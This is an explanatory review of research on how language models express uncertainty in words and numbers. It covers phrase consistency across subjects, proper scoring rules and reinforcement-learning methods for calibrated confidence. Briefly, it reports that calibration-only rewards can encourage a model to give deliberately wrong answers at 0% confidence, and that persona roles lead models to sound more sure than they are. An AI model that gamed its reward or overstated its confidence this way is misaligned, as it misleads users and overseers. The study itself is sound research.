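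The phrases rarely signalled very low odds, which Liu and colleagues see as a further failure. Only four of the 49 combinations of model and dataset had a phrase whose answers were right less than 10% of the time. But every question offered a fixed choice, so a model that thought an answer had a 5% chance of being right should have picked another. On a yes/no question, if the answers given with a phrase were right 5% of the time, the opposite answers would be right 95% of the time. The lack of such phrases is therefore weak evidence about the models' vocabulary.

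The number of answer options also affects how often answers marked with a given phrase are correct. If a model says "I'm guessing" only when it has no idea, those answers will be right half the time on yes/no questions and 20% of the time on questions with five options. The phrase's marker confidence would differ by 30 points between those datasets even though the model used it in exactly the same way.

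### What one unchanged rule could produce

A similar problem affects every phrase, because the average depends on the questions as well as on the speaker's rule. Suppose a model always says "likely" when its internal confidence is 60%, 70% or 80%, and never otherwise. In two subjects, it uses the word 100 times each:

| Internal confidence | Hard subject | Easy subject |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 80 answers | 10 answers |
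| 70% | 10 answers | 10 answers |
| 80% | 10 answers | 80 answers |
| Average for "likely" | 63% | 77% |

The rule is the same in both subjects, but marker internal confidence differs by 14 points. In general, if r(c) is the share of answers at confidence c that get the word "likely", and h(c) is the number of answers at that confidence in a subject, the average is

sum of c × r(c) × h(c) ÷ sum of r(c) × h(c).

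The model's rule for choosing phrases is r, and h depends on the subject. Both marker studies measured the average, which changes when either r or h changes, so a difference between datasets doesn't by itself show that the model's rule changed.

If a model follows a fixed rule, its average for "likely" must fall within the range of confidence for which it uses the word. Qwen3-32B's average for "likely" ran from 0.57 to 0.96 across the 11 datasets, so a band of 60 to 80% can't explain it. Either the model used the word differently in different datasets, or its "likely" covers everything from little better than even odds to near certainty. The second would count as phrase consistency, but it would make the word almost useless to a reader.

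Liu and Cohan's prompt may have led Qwen3-32B to use "likely" more broadly than people do. Someone who is 96% sure that carbonated drinks contain carbon dioxide would normally just say so. The prompt asked for a hedged answer, and the model replied that it was "likely" carbon dioxide, although all of its repeated answers agreed. A model that must hedge on easy questions will attach mild hedges to claims it is sure of, which raises the average internal confidence for those phrases on easy datasets. Liu and Cohan found that phrases with high average internal confidence were also furthest from what human readers would take them to mean.

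Phrase values can also be stable across datasets because the phrases carry little information. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest shift in phrase values across datasets, with a coefficient of 0.11 each, and among the lowest errors on other datasets. But their phrases also differed least from one another within a dataset, with a coefficient of 0.08. If a model almost always gives the same answer when asked again, its internal confidence is close to 1 whether it writes "likely" or "possibly", so every phrase has nearly the same value on every dataset. Its phrase values would be stable even if it hadn't learned to match its words to its confidence.

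Liu and Cohan argue that the models had a range of confidence to express, since their internal confidence ran from 0 to 1 in most tasks. But the lowest and highest values don't show how the rest are distributed. If 95 out of 100 answers in a dataset have a confidence of 1, another can still have a confidence of 0.

Neither team reports whether answers with the same internal confidence got the same phrases in different subjects. Liu and Cohan's data would allow that comparison, because they have an internal confidence score for every sentence. The existing results show that readers can't assume a phrase has the same value in every subject, but without the comparison it's unclear how much of the difference comes from changes in the models' word choice.

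The sampling method also makes the results less certain. In one of Liu and Cohan's examples, Qwen3-32B's sentence "I am uncertain that Veselin Vujović was born in Belgrade, Serbia" got an internal confidence of 1.00. The judge checked whether the whole sentence was consistent with the other answers, so 20 more answers expressing the same doubt might have counted as agreement. The score may therefore reflect consistent doubt rather than confidence about his birthplace. The list of phrases also includes "often", which in a sentence about algae in cold oceans describes frequency rather than the speaker's confidence.

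### Whether the phrases keep their order

A model's phrases could stand for different probabilities in different subjects but stay in the same order. "Likely" might mean 70% in history and 90% in medicine, and "possibly" 50% and 80%. A reader would then know that "likely" is the stronger claim within each subject, even without knowing the odds. To test whether the order stays the same, both teams ranked each model's phrases in every dataset and averaged the rank correlations between pairs of datasets.

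The results seem to conflict. Liu and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.21, with no model above 0.37. Liu and Cohan found 0.68 or more for 11 of their 13 models.

Much of the difference comes from answers without a hedge. Models are usually most confident in these answers, so the "no phrase" category tends to rank first in every dataset, and one category with a fixed rank can raise a correlation a lot. Suppose a model's average internal confidence is 0.95 for unhedged answers, 0.80 for "likely", 0.78 for "probably" and 0.76 for "possibly" in one dataset, and 0.90, 0.70, 0.72 and 0.74 in another. The order of the three hedges is reversed, so their rank correlation is −1, but including unhedged answers raises it to 0.2. If the hedges were in random order, the correlation would average 0 without the unhedged answers and 0.6 with them.

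When Liu and Cohan left out unhedged answers, the correlation fell for 11 of the 13 models. It fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B, from 0.76 to 0.03 for Gemini 3 Flash, and from about 0.73 to 0.39 on average. The models were reliable at deciding when to hedge, but much less reliable at choosing which hedge to use. Leaving out unhedged answers also brought the 2026 result closer to the 2025 one for Llama 3.1 8B, the only model in both studies. Its correlation was 0.46 in the 2026 study with unhedged answers and 0.18 without them, compared with 0.11 in the 2025 study.

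Both studies counted unhedged answers as a category, but Liu and colleagues' prompt required a phrase after every answer, which probably left fewer unhedged answers to anchor the rankings. The studies also used different measures, and a right-or-wrong result is noisier than an estimate of internal confidence. If a phrase is right 80% of the time, its measured accuracy over ten uses will typically be off by about 13 points by chance. Qwen3-32B's confidence in its "likely" sentences on PopQA had a standard deviation of 0.17, so an average of ten would typically be off by only about 5 points. Noise can't be the whole explanation, because the correlation in the 2025 study stayed at 0.21 when the researchers kept only phrases with 100 or more uses.

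A low rank correlation may also make a model look worse than it is. Among six phrases that Liu and Cohan list for Qwen3-32B, "probably" had a higher average confidence than "possibly" in all 11 datasets, and "likely" was above "might" in ten. "Probably" and "likely" were never more than 0.05 apart, so small differences decide which ranks higher, and their order has almost no effect on a reader. Mosteller and his colleagues found that human readers also treat "probable" and "likely" as interchangeable. A better measure would penalise a model for swapping "probably" with "possibly" but not with "likely".

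The ranking of phrases changes with difficulty even within a subject. Liu and colleagues compared rankings on two sets of mathematics problems, one at school level and one much harder. The rankings correlated at 0.38 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.26 for the Mistral model. They describe both figures as low, but the same models averaged only 0.12 and 0.11 over all pairs of datasets. Changing only the difficulty seems to alter the rankings less than changing the subject and format as well, although two models are limited evidence.

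### Larger models, prompts and reasoning

Both teams report that more capable models use phrases more consistently. In the 2025 experiment, a model's average accuracy had a correlation of −0.88 with the spread of its phrase values across datasets and 0.75 with its rank agreement. The equivalent correlations in the 2026 experiment were weaker, at −0.44 and 0.33. Within the Qwen3 family, the error on other datasets fell steadily from 0.26 for the smallest model to 0.13 for the largest.

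Larger models did not always do better. GPT-5 and GPT-5 Nano had the same error on other datasets, 0.26, and GPT-5 Mini had a lower error than both. Much of Qwen3-32B's steadiness came from its choice of when not to hedge. Without unhedged answers, it lost its advantage over the 8B model. Its error on other datasets rose to 0.17, against 0.15 for the smaller model, and its rank agreement was 0.27 against 0.47.

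Accurate models may also have an advantage partly because of arithmetic. If a model gets between 85% and 95% of questions right on every dataset, the values of its phrases have little room to vary. The coefficient of variation strengthens this effect because it divides the standard deviation by the mean, so a standard deviation of 0.1 gives 0.20 when phrases average 0.5 and 0.11 when they average 0.9. A fair test of model size would give stronger models harder questions, so that all had similar accuracy. In Liu and Cohan's experiment, more capable models also separated their phrases less within a dataset (a correlation of −0.61). Their charts suggest that larger models group phrases into more distinct levels of confidence, but those levels lie close together.

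Liu and Cohan tried a prompt that told the model it was highly aware of its own confidence and uncertainty. Earlier work they co-wrote had found that such prompts bring models' hedging closer to what human readers expect. In all four models tested, the new prompt left the shift between datasets roughly unchanged and reduced the differences between phrases. For Llama 3.1 8B, the spread between phrases within a dataset fell from 0.29 to 0.13. Such a prompt does not seem to make a model's "likely" more distinct from its "possibly". Liu and colleagues tested five versions of their prompt on two models and four datasets and found only slight changes, so their results probably don't depend on the exact wording.

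Neither experiment covers models that reason at length before answering. Liu and Cohan turned reasoning off, or down to its lowest setting where they couldn't disable it. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) studied models' written reasoning in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*. They scored how decisive each step sounded and estimated the model's internal confidence from its internal activity, the probabilities of its words, and repeated sampling. They found that training models to reason did not bring their wording closer to their confidence.

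The three estimates often disagreed, even about which subject a model was more confident in. The reasoning model QwQ-32B was 82% accurate on legal questions but only 11% accurate on a very hard exam written by experts. From the legal questions to the exam, the confidence estimate from internal activity rose from 0.77 to 0.82, while the one from word probabilities fell from 0.74 to 0.61 and the one from sampling fell from 0.81 to 0.70. The model's wording became less decisive, from 0.62 to 0.55, which fits the drop in the sampling estimate but not the rise in the internal activity estimate. Marker internal confidence depends on sampling alone, so some of its shifts between datasets might look different with another estimate.

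### The same question for a different listener

When the subject changes, the questions change too, and so does the model's chance of answering correctly. Ulmer and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the questions fixed and changing who asked them. They put 250 trivia questions to six commercial models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and assigned each model a role, such as an employee trying to impress a boss or a suspect trying to dispel an interrogator's suspicion. A consistent model would hedge an uncertain answer the same way in every scenario.

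In a neutral setting, most models either expressed no uncertainty or used only words or only numbers. As a citizen addressing a monarch, they almost always expressed uncertainty, often with words and numbers together. To check whether the words matched the answers, Ulmer and colleagues used Yule's Y, which compares phrases that strengthen a claim with phrases that weaken it:

Y = (√(ad) − √(bc)) ÷ (√(ad) + √(bc)),

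where a and b are the numbers of right and wrong answers with a strengthening phrase, and c and d are the numbers of right and wrong answers with a weakening one. If a model is right in 36 of 40 answers where it sounds sure and in 16 of 32 where it sounds doubtful, Y is (24 − 8) ÷ (24 + 8) = 0.5. A value of 1 means that the model strengthens only right answers and weakens only wrong ones, and −1 means the reverse. The scores ranged from perfect to negative, and the same model's score changed drastically between roles. The errors in numerical confidence reached 44%.

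This experiment is closer to a test of phrase consistency than either marker study, because the questions and their difficulty stayed the same. But telling a model to impress its boss encourages it to sound more confident than it is. The experiment shows that a role can change how a model hedges, but not that an ordinary user who mentions their job would get different wording for the same odds.

Ulmer and colleagues also asked each model 100 questions from each of several subject areas of the MMLU exam. Whether the models expressed confidence in words or numbers varied widely between subjects, and so did how well either matched their accuracy. One reason might be that models copy the hedging habits of the texts they learned from. The researchers counted uncertainty phrases in newspapers, books, scientific papers and online comments, and found that different phrases were common in each. Phrases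 common in these texts also tended to be common in the models' answers, with rank correlations between 0.33 and 0.53. A model might then hedge a physics answer as a physicist would and a film answer as a fan would, even if it were equally sure of both. Ulmer and colleagues could not confirm that the models had trained on these texts, and the overlap could also arise because some phrases are common everywhere.

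### Answers that nobody asked a model to hedge

People rarely ask for "one epistemic marker" in ordinary use, and models hedge less without that request. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) asked five open models 142 factual questions, instructing them only to answer accurately and concisely. Each question came in a complete version and a version missing a key detail. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" Two researchers then coded how sure each answer sounded.

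Models gave 75.3% of their wrong answers without a hedge. The share ranged from 60.8% for Google's Gemma 4 31B to 82.5% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time, compared with 40.2% for unhedged answers. But the wording was still a weak guide to which answers were right, scoring 0.56 where 0.5 is chance.

These figures probably overstate how often the models answered without hedging. The researchers counted "I think" and "might" as hedges but grouped "likely" with plain statements in a middle category, so a wrong answer that used "likely" counted as unhedged. The two coders also agreed only moderately at first on how sure the answers sounded, and agreed perfectly only after rereading the definitions and scoring that part again.

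The questions with missing details are more relevant to phrase consistency, because a model that answers one has to guess what it is about and is more likely to be wrong. The models asked for clarification or declined in 33.7% of these cases. When they answered, they were wrong 52.0% of the time, compared with 39.1% for complete questions. But they hedged 27.3% of their wrong answers to incomplete questions and 22.3% of their wrong answers to complete ones, a difference that could be due to chance. They also hedged 16.4% of their right answers to incomplete questions, twice the 8.2% for complete ones, so they did become somewhat more cautious. They mentioned the missing detail or stated what they had assumed in only 5.7% of the answers they attempted.

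An earlier test found even fewer hedges. Ulmer and colleagues recount that in March 2025 the *Columbia Journalism Review* asked chatbots to identify news articles from excerpts. ChatGPT was wrong 67% of the time, but it used phrases such as "it's possible" in only 7.5% of its responses and never declined to answer.

When a model rarely hedges, it is hard to learn what its hedges mean. As Sadi and colleagues define hedging, the models hedged roughly one in six of the answers they attempted. Someone who asked 20 questions in each of five subjects would see three or four hedged answers per subject, spread over several phrases, and could not tell whether "I think" meant the same thing in every subject. The marker studies collected enough hedges by requiring them and asking thousands of questions, but a model may use different phrases when it isn't told to hedge, or the same phrases may mean something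 different.

There seems to be no published study of whether assistants in real conversations use "likely" or "I think" for similar odds in different subjects. Public chat logs would be the natural place to check. WildChat, one of the largest collections, contains a million conversations between ChatGPT and users who agreed to share them, recorded from April 2023 to May 2024, and LMSYS-Chat-1M covers 25 models. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) draws on WildChat, but it examines how users word their requests.

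Such a study would be difficult. Many requests in real logs have no single right answer, and someone would have to check the rest by hand, so marker confidence would take a lot of work to calculate. Marker internal confidence would require sampling new answers from the same model version, given the same preceding conversation, and companies retire old versions. Researchers could still look for cases where many users asked nearly the same factual question in different settings, and compare the phrases in the replies. Unlike the role-playing experiment, this would show whether wording changes when nobody has told the model to impress anyone.

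## Training stated confidence with reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, a formula gives each one a reward, and training makes the better-rewarded answers more likely. Developers use it to teach models to reason, usually with a reward of 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones.

A reward for correctness alone ignores confidence, so a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that training with this reward can make a model's confidence less reliable. On questions unlike those in training, it raised one model's calibration error from 40 to 46 points. Several teams have since added stated confidence to the reward. Nearly all of them train models to state confidence as a number, but the same arithmetic applies to phrases.

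### A reward that is highest at the true probability

Reinforcement learning can train stated confidence with a reward based on a proper scoring rule, a formula whose expected score is best when the stated probability equals the true one. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) had a model reason, answer a question and state a probability p that the answer was right. The reward was 2p − p² if the answer was right and −p² if it was wrong.

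Suppose the answer has a chance q of being right. The expected reward is

q(2p − p²) + (1 − q)(−p²) = 2pq − p² = q² − (p − q)².

The last term is zero when p = q and lowers the reward otherwise, so the average reward is highest when the model states the true probability. With q = 0.7, the average reward is 0.45 for a stated confidence of 50%, 0.49 for 70% and 0.43 for 95%. An error of 10 percentage points lowers the average reward by only 0.01, and an error of 30 points lowers it by 0.09.

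A model that states the true probability earns q² on average, so it also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Damani and colleagues derived the same formula differently. They gave 1 point for a right answer and subtracted the Brier penalty, so a right answer scores 1 − (1 − p)², or 2p − p². Without the extra point, a model could avoid any loss by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence, while an honest answer at 70% would lose 0.21 on average. Damani and colleagues warn that earlier methods, which rewarded calibration alone, encourage this, particularly in larger models.

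The extra point does not fix the logarithmic score, another common scoring rule, which has no upper limit on its penalty. Even with the extra point, an honest answer at 30% confidence earns about −0.31 on average, so a deliberately wrong answer at 0% still scores higher.

An answer is either right or wrong once the model has written it, so q is the chance that it is right, given what the model can tell about the question. The reward therefore trains calibration, not faithfulness. It lowers stated confidence even on questions where the model would make the same mistake every time, if the model can learn to recognise them.

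### Three phrases with fixed values

The following illustration applies the reward to words. Suppose a model can't state a number and must choose one of three phrases, which the reward formula treats as 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. If its answer has a 78% chance of being right, it can expect to earn:

| Phrase | Fixed value | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| "possibly" | 0.5 | 0.530 |
| "probably" | 0.7 | 0.602 |
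| "almost certainly" | 0.9 | 0.594 |

The formula contains the chance of being right and the phrase's value but not the subject, so "probably" is the best choice at 78% in history, medicine or anything else. The cut-offs fall halfway between the phrases' values, at 60% and 80%, and a model that kept to them would use its phrases consistently. It would lose at most 0.01 per answer by using phrases instead of numbers when its chance of being right is between 40% and 100%.

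The incentive is weak near a cut-off, though. At 78%, "almost certainly" scores only 0.008 less than "probably", so training would barely discourage it. The model must also recognise when the chance is 78%. If it mistakes 60% for 78% on history questions, it will say "probably" too often on them. The reward can correct this only if the training questions include history, or if what the model learns on other subjects carries over.

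In *ConfTuner*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of the result for evenly spaced values. They use supervised training, in which a model learns from labelled examples instead of from rewards for its own attempts. Their penalty is the average Brier score over every number the model might have stated, weighted by how likely it was to state each one. This penalty is lowest when the model always picks the value closest to its true chance of being right, so a model with a 66.7% chance should say 67%.

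Guo and colleagues came closer to training a single word. In a second experiment, the model could write a marker meaning "uncertain" while it reasoned. A right answer earned 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it, while a wrong answer lost 2 points without it and scored 0 with it. If the model has a chance q of being right, its expected score is 7q − 2 without the marker and 3.5q with it, so it should use the marker whenever q is below about 57%, whatever the subject. Training raised the share of wrong answers that came with the marker from 38.0% to 58.7% across six sets of factual questions.

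### When the reward depends on a reader

In an earlier paper, *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 7B to write paragraphs that help a reader make accurate forecasts, with statements such as "I estimate with 75% confidence". During training, another model acted as the reader and used each paragraph to forecast the answer to a related question. The reward was the logarithm of the probability that the reader gave to the right answer.

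This reward does not tie a phrase to a fixed probability. Suppose readers take "likely" to mean 72% for a common event and 60% for a rare one, as in the earlier example of base rates. To convey 72% for the rare event, the model has to use a stronger phrase, and it gets a higher reward for doing so. The reward favours matching readers' interpretations, so it favours using phrases consistently only if readers interpret each phrase the same way in every context.

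The method carried over to new subjects. Although the model was trained on trivia, its paragraphs led to better-calibrated forecasts on science and biomedical questions than those of models trained only for factual accuracy. It also did better on biographies of 500 people, a task it had never practised. To score the biographies, Band and colleagues had Claude 2 turn phrases into numbers, guided by a short list from a study of human readers. This test therefore relied partly on a fixed phrase scale, which the reward did not use.

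### Questions from other subjects

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so that the model often had to guess. After answering, the model wrote an analysis of its uncertainty and then gave its confidence as a number. On new questions of the same kind, its calibration error was 3 points and its accuracy was 62.1%, compared with 37 points and 63.0% after ordinary reinforcement learning.

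On six other sets of questions, including trivia, mathematics and science, the error was 21 points, about half the untrained model's 40 but seven times the error on the training subject. In the three-phrase illustration, neighbouring phrases are 20 points apart, so an error of this size would often put a claim one phrase too high or too low.

The reward mattered more than the instruction to think about uncertainty. When the researchers gave the conventionally trained model that instruction, its error on other subjects fell only from 46 to 39 points. The model trained with the new reward had an error of 26 points even when told to skip the analysis.

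Damani and colleagues also checked whether the model's stated confidence was consistent across separate attempts at the same question. If a question has one right answer, the model's confidence in different answers should total no more than 100%. The totals clustered around 100% on HotpotQA but exceeded it on unfamiliar questions. A model that gives 70% to each of two possible birthplaces for the same person would call both "probable" under a fixed scale.

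Guo and colleagues report larger gains, but only on factual questions. Across five question sets, calibration error fell from 35.7 to 3.6 points, and the share of exactly right answers rose from 24.5% to 27.4%. They also report that the share of wrong answers given with confidence above 0.5 fell from 88.5% to 3.2%. However, in another breakdown in the same paper, the figures for confidence above 0.7 are nearly identical to these, and 34.9% of wrong answers are still above 0.5 after training. The 3.2% therefore probably refers to the 0.7 cut-off.

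The trained model also did better than it would have by always stating its average accuracy. In one test it was right 35.8% of the time, so stating 35.8% confidence in every answer would have produced a Brier score of 0.230. The model scored 0.166, so its stated confidence helped separate right answers from wrong ones.

The best evidence of transfer comes from long answers. In *LoVEC*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained models to put a confidence score from 0 to 10 after each sentence. The training questions asked about people, places and other things that users had discussed with chatbots. A copy of the model checked each sentence against search results, and a logarithmic reward punished confident falsehoods most heavily. The researchers then had the models score sentences in a fixed text, so that a model couldn't improve its results by writing safer sentences.

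After reinforcement learning, Llama 3 8B had a calibration error of 2.5 points on new topics from the same collection, 4.2 on biographies and 6.2 on a set about people, cities, films and companies. With supervised training alone, the errors were 15.2, 25.8 and 25.9 points. But all three tests used encyclopaedia-style descriptions, so they differed from the training material much less than mathematics differs from trivia.

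Zhang and colleagues also looked at how each model ranked the possible scores by probability. After a true sentence about King's College, Cambridge, the model trained with rewards ranked 10 first, followed by 9, 8, 7 and 6. The supervised model ranked 10 first, followed by 0, 1, 4 and 8. When the target is 10, ordinary supervised training treats 9 and 0 as equally wrong, whereas reinforcement learning gives 9 nearly the full reward. Phrases need to be learned in order too, so that a model that misses the right phrase for high confidence picks a neighbouring one and not "unlikely".

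*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports worse results from training a newer model, Qwen3-8B, on mathematics with Damani and colleagues' reward. The model's error averaged 14.5 points on eight mathematics tests and 31.2 points on eight tests of general knowledge and reasoning.

On two of the tests, the model's average stated confidence was about 75%, but it was right on only about 52% of questions in a hard mathematics test and about 23% of a set of open factual questions. Its average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 23.0 points on the first and 52.4 points on the second. The same stated percentage can therefore correspond to different accuracy in different subjects, just as the same phrase can, even after training with a proper scoring rule.

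The table compares calibration errors, in points, before and after training:

| Training | Trained subject, before | Trained subject, after | Other subjects, before | Other subjects, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues, factual questions | 53 | 3 | 40 | 21 |
| Damani and colleagues, mathematics | 39 | 10 | 45 | 25 |
| Wang and colleagues, mathematics | 34 | 14 | 47 | 31 |
| Li and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | 48 | 4 | 23 | 13 |
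| Li and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | 63 | 42 | 31 | 25 |
| Li and colleagues, Ministral 8B | 68 | 10 | 38 | 21 |

Li and colleagues trained their models on HotpotQA with the supervised method and averaged their figures for other subjects over four sets of questions. Training reduced the error on other subjects in every row. That error remained much larger than the error on the trained subject in every row except Qwen2.5-7B's, and that model learned little even on its training questions.

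### Collapse to a few numbers

Wang and colleagues trace much of the problem to the confidence levels that models give before reinforcement learning. They sampled answers from three models and found that fewer than 5% came with a confidence below 0.5, even though many of the answers were wrong. Reinforcement learning can only reward outputs that a model produces, so a model that never gives a confidence of 0.3 can't learn that 0.3 would have received a higher reward.

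They prove that training pushes on each number in proportion to how often the model already states it. If a model gives the same number 98% of the time, the total push on its choice of numbers can't exceed 0.04, however badly that number fits, whereas it can reach 0.5 for a model split evenly between two numbers. Li and colleagues' penalty is the same expected value, so the limit applies to their method too. This may help explain why Qwen2.5-7B changed so little.

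Training improves average calibration without teaching the model to separate its right answers from its wrong ones. Wang and colleagues followed three reward methods, including Damani and colleagues', and in each the calibration error fell during training, from 24–26 points to 8–14. But the score for how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones also fell, from 0.71–0.74 to 0.64–0.68. Across five methods, a model's three most common confidence numbers covered 66% to 96% of its answers after training. With Damani and colleagues' reward, accuracy was 39 points lower on a hard mathematics test than on an easier one, but average confidence was only about 10 points lower. A fixed phrase scale would give most of such a model's answers the same two or three phrases.

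Wang and colleagues' remedy is a round of supervised training before reinforcement learning. They sampled 50 answers to each question and calculated the share that were right. The target confidence for a right answer was halfway between that share and 1, and the target for a wrong answer was halfway between that share and 0. If 30 of the 50 answers were right, the right ones got a target of 0.8 and the wrong ones 0.3. They then used equal numbers of examples for each target value, so that the model practised low numbers as often as high ones. The model learned to state confidence from both right and wrong answers, but learned its reasoning only from the right ones.

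This preparation lowered the error of Damani and colleagues' method from 14.5 to 8.6 points on mathematics and from 31.2 to 18.2 on other subjects. On average, it also improved calibration and discrimination for the four other reward methods on both mathematics and other subjects. Models used many more distinct confidence numbers, and accuracy rose slightly. But the error was still about twice as large outside mathematics as in it, so the narrow range of numbers explains only part of the failure to transfer.

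A smaller study shows that training without low-confidence examples can fail completely. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) tested supervised training on Gemma 3 4B. Before collecting evaluation data, Cacioli registered the plan and the results that would end the project. The model answered each trivia question ten times, and the number of right answers set its target confidence, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. The plan was to keep only questions whose most common answer was right, to avoid training on false answers.

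After training, the score for separating right answers from wrong ones fell from 0.554 to 0.509, and accuracy fell by 7.6 points. The registered rules required stopping at that point. The filter had removed almost every low confidence target, so the model could do well in training by giving 95% as its confidence every time.

Cacioli then removed the filter and trained again on all 2,000 questions. The score rose to 0.774, but the model now used essentially two numbers, 5% and 95%. It correctly answered 22.3% of the 494 test questions where it said 5%, and 77.1% of the 498 where it said 95%. On a mixed exam that it hadn't trained on, the score was only 0.616, up from 0.535 before training. This retraining was exploratory, and the study covers one small model and one training run. The training data also encouraged the two extremes, because the model had got 85% of the questions either right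 all ten times or wrong all ten times.

Other researchers are changing how training uses confidence. Training usually gives every word of an attempt the same credit, so the few characters that state the confidence get the same reward as all the reasoning before them. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) argues that writing confidence as text makes training inefficient, and proposes a separate readout that training can adjust directly. *RL-ARC* (2026) keeps confidence as text, but its reward also uses the confidence a model states while reasoning.

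### Training on labels

In an experiment close to the three-phrase illustration, Wang and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B with Damani and colleagues' reward to say "low", "medium" or "high" instead of a number. They scored the labels as confidences of 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75. The labels had a larger calibration error than numbers on mathematics (17.7 points against 14.1) but a smaller one on other subjects (24.1 against 32.8).

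The labels may do better on unfamiliar subjects mostly because the highest label, "high", stands for only 75% confidence. If a model is right 25% of the time, saying "high" for everything overstates its accuracy by 50 points, while saying 95% overstates it by 70. The labels were worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, scoring 0.64 on these subjects compared with 0.69 for numbers. Since neighbouring labels are 25 points apart, an error of 24 points is about one label.

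Preliminary supervised training reduced the labels' error on other subjects to 20.3 points, a smaller improvement than for numbers. Supervised training and reinforcement learning also defined the labels differently, which prevents a model from learning one meaning for each word. Supervised training labeled a target of 65% "medium" because "high" began at two thirds, but reinforcement learning scored "high" as 75%, which is closer to 65% than the value for "medium" is.

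Li and colleagues trained models to state their confidence as percentages, then tested whether the training carried over to words by asking for "high", "medium" or "low" confidence on five sets of questions. The labels separated right answers from wrong ones better than labels from the other methods they compared, but slightly less well than percentages did. They did not measure calibration because the three words have no agreed values. The result suggests that a model can carry its ranking of answers by confidence over from numbers to words, but it does not establish that "high" stands for the same percentage in each subject. Rewriting the number into a phrase from a published scale, or training the wording with metacognitive feedback, would link words to numbers more directly.

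## Turning a trained number into a phrase

If a model states a reliable confidence number with each claim, a phrase scale can turn that number into words. The words will be consistent only if the number means the same thing in every subject and the scale gives similar phrases for it each time. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) splits the job between two models. One learns to put a number after every sentence, and the other rewrites the text with phrases that fit the numbers. Other researchers have trained a model to write the phrases itself, or corrected the wording of finished answers without retraining the model.

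### Measuring faithfulness over many answers

Yona and colleagues score each response as 1 minus the average gap between stated and internal confidence, but a simple average of these scores is misleadingly high for a model that is usually sure. Suppose a model's internal confidence is 1 for 90 answers and 0 for the other 10, and it states all 100 without hedging. Its average score is 0.90, even though its wording is the same for answers it is sure of and answers it has no confidence in. They therefore sort the answers into ten bands of internal confidence and count each band equally, which lowers this model's score to 0.5.

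Liu and colleagues changed the weights because a model may have no answers in some bands. If its internal confidence never drops below 0.6, filling the empty bands with 0.5 lowers its score even when its wording matches its confidence perfectly. Their version sorts the answers by internal confidence, splits them into equal-sized groups, and weights each group by how much of the scale it covers. If three groups cover 0–0.5, 0.5–0.9 and 0.9–1 and score 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0, the total is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.72.

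A score of 0.7 is weak evidence that a model's words separate its strong claims from its weak ones. Papers that use these scores describe 0.5 as the result for wording unrelated to internal confidence, which is right for a model that always sounds certain. But a model that rated every claim at 50% would score 0.75 if its internal confidence were spread evenly over the whole scale, because the gap between its stated and internal confidence would average 0.25.

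### Rewarding an accurate self-assessment

Training begins by teaching the model the format from examples. Liu and colleagues took 200 questions from each of ten datasets and had the model answer each question 21 times. They used the other 20 answers to estimate the model's internal confidence in each sentence of the first answer, then trained the model to give those estimates as numbers.

The researchers then chose 2,000 PopQA questions for reinforcement learning. The model answered candidate questions in hedged language and rated, from 0 to 100, how well its wording matched its internal confidence. The researchers kept the 1,000 questions with the highest ratings and the 1,000 with the lowest.

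During reinforcement learning, the model writes 32 answers to each question, with a number after every sentence. A larger model then estimates each sentence's internal confidence by comparing the sentence with the sampled answers. If the stated number is c and the internal confidence is g, the reward for the sentence is 1 − (c − g)². Damani and colleagues' reward for calibration has the same form, but it compares the stated number with whether the answer is right. Smaller rewards for accuracy, calibration and correct formatting protect the model's other abilities.

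The new part is metacognitive feedback. (Metacognition means monitoring one's own thinking.) After each answer, the researchers ask the model how confident it is that its stated numbers match its internal confidence. They compare its prediction with the share of sentences whose number was actually within 0.10 of internal confidence. The accuracy of the self-assessment is

Z = 1 − (predicted share − actual share)².

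Reinforcement learning favours answers that score above their group's average. When an answer's faithfulness reward is above that average, the new method multiplies the excess by 1 + Z, and it leaves below-average rewards unchanged. Suppose a one-sentence answer states 0.80, its internal confidence is 0.75, and its faithfulness reward is 0.8 points above the average. The stated number is within 0.10 of its internal confidence, so the actual share is 1. If the model predicted a share of 0.9, Z is 0.99 and the excess grows to 1.59. If it predicted 0.3, Z is 0.51 and the excess grows only to 1.21. Training favours the answer in both cases, but more strongly when the model's prediction was more accurate.

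Liu and colleagues reason that a model that learns to predict its own performance also picks up signals about how to improve it. When they roughly doubled the weight on faithfulness in an early version of the setup, the score fell from 0.65 to 0.57, which suggests that the multiplier doesn't work simply by making faithfulness count for more.

### How much the feedback added

The table gives average faithfulness over the ten datasets, which cover trivia, science, mathematics, language understanding and the detection of false statements:

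| Model | Before training | Plain reinforcement learning | With feedback, in numbers | With feedback, in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.83 |

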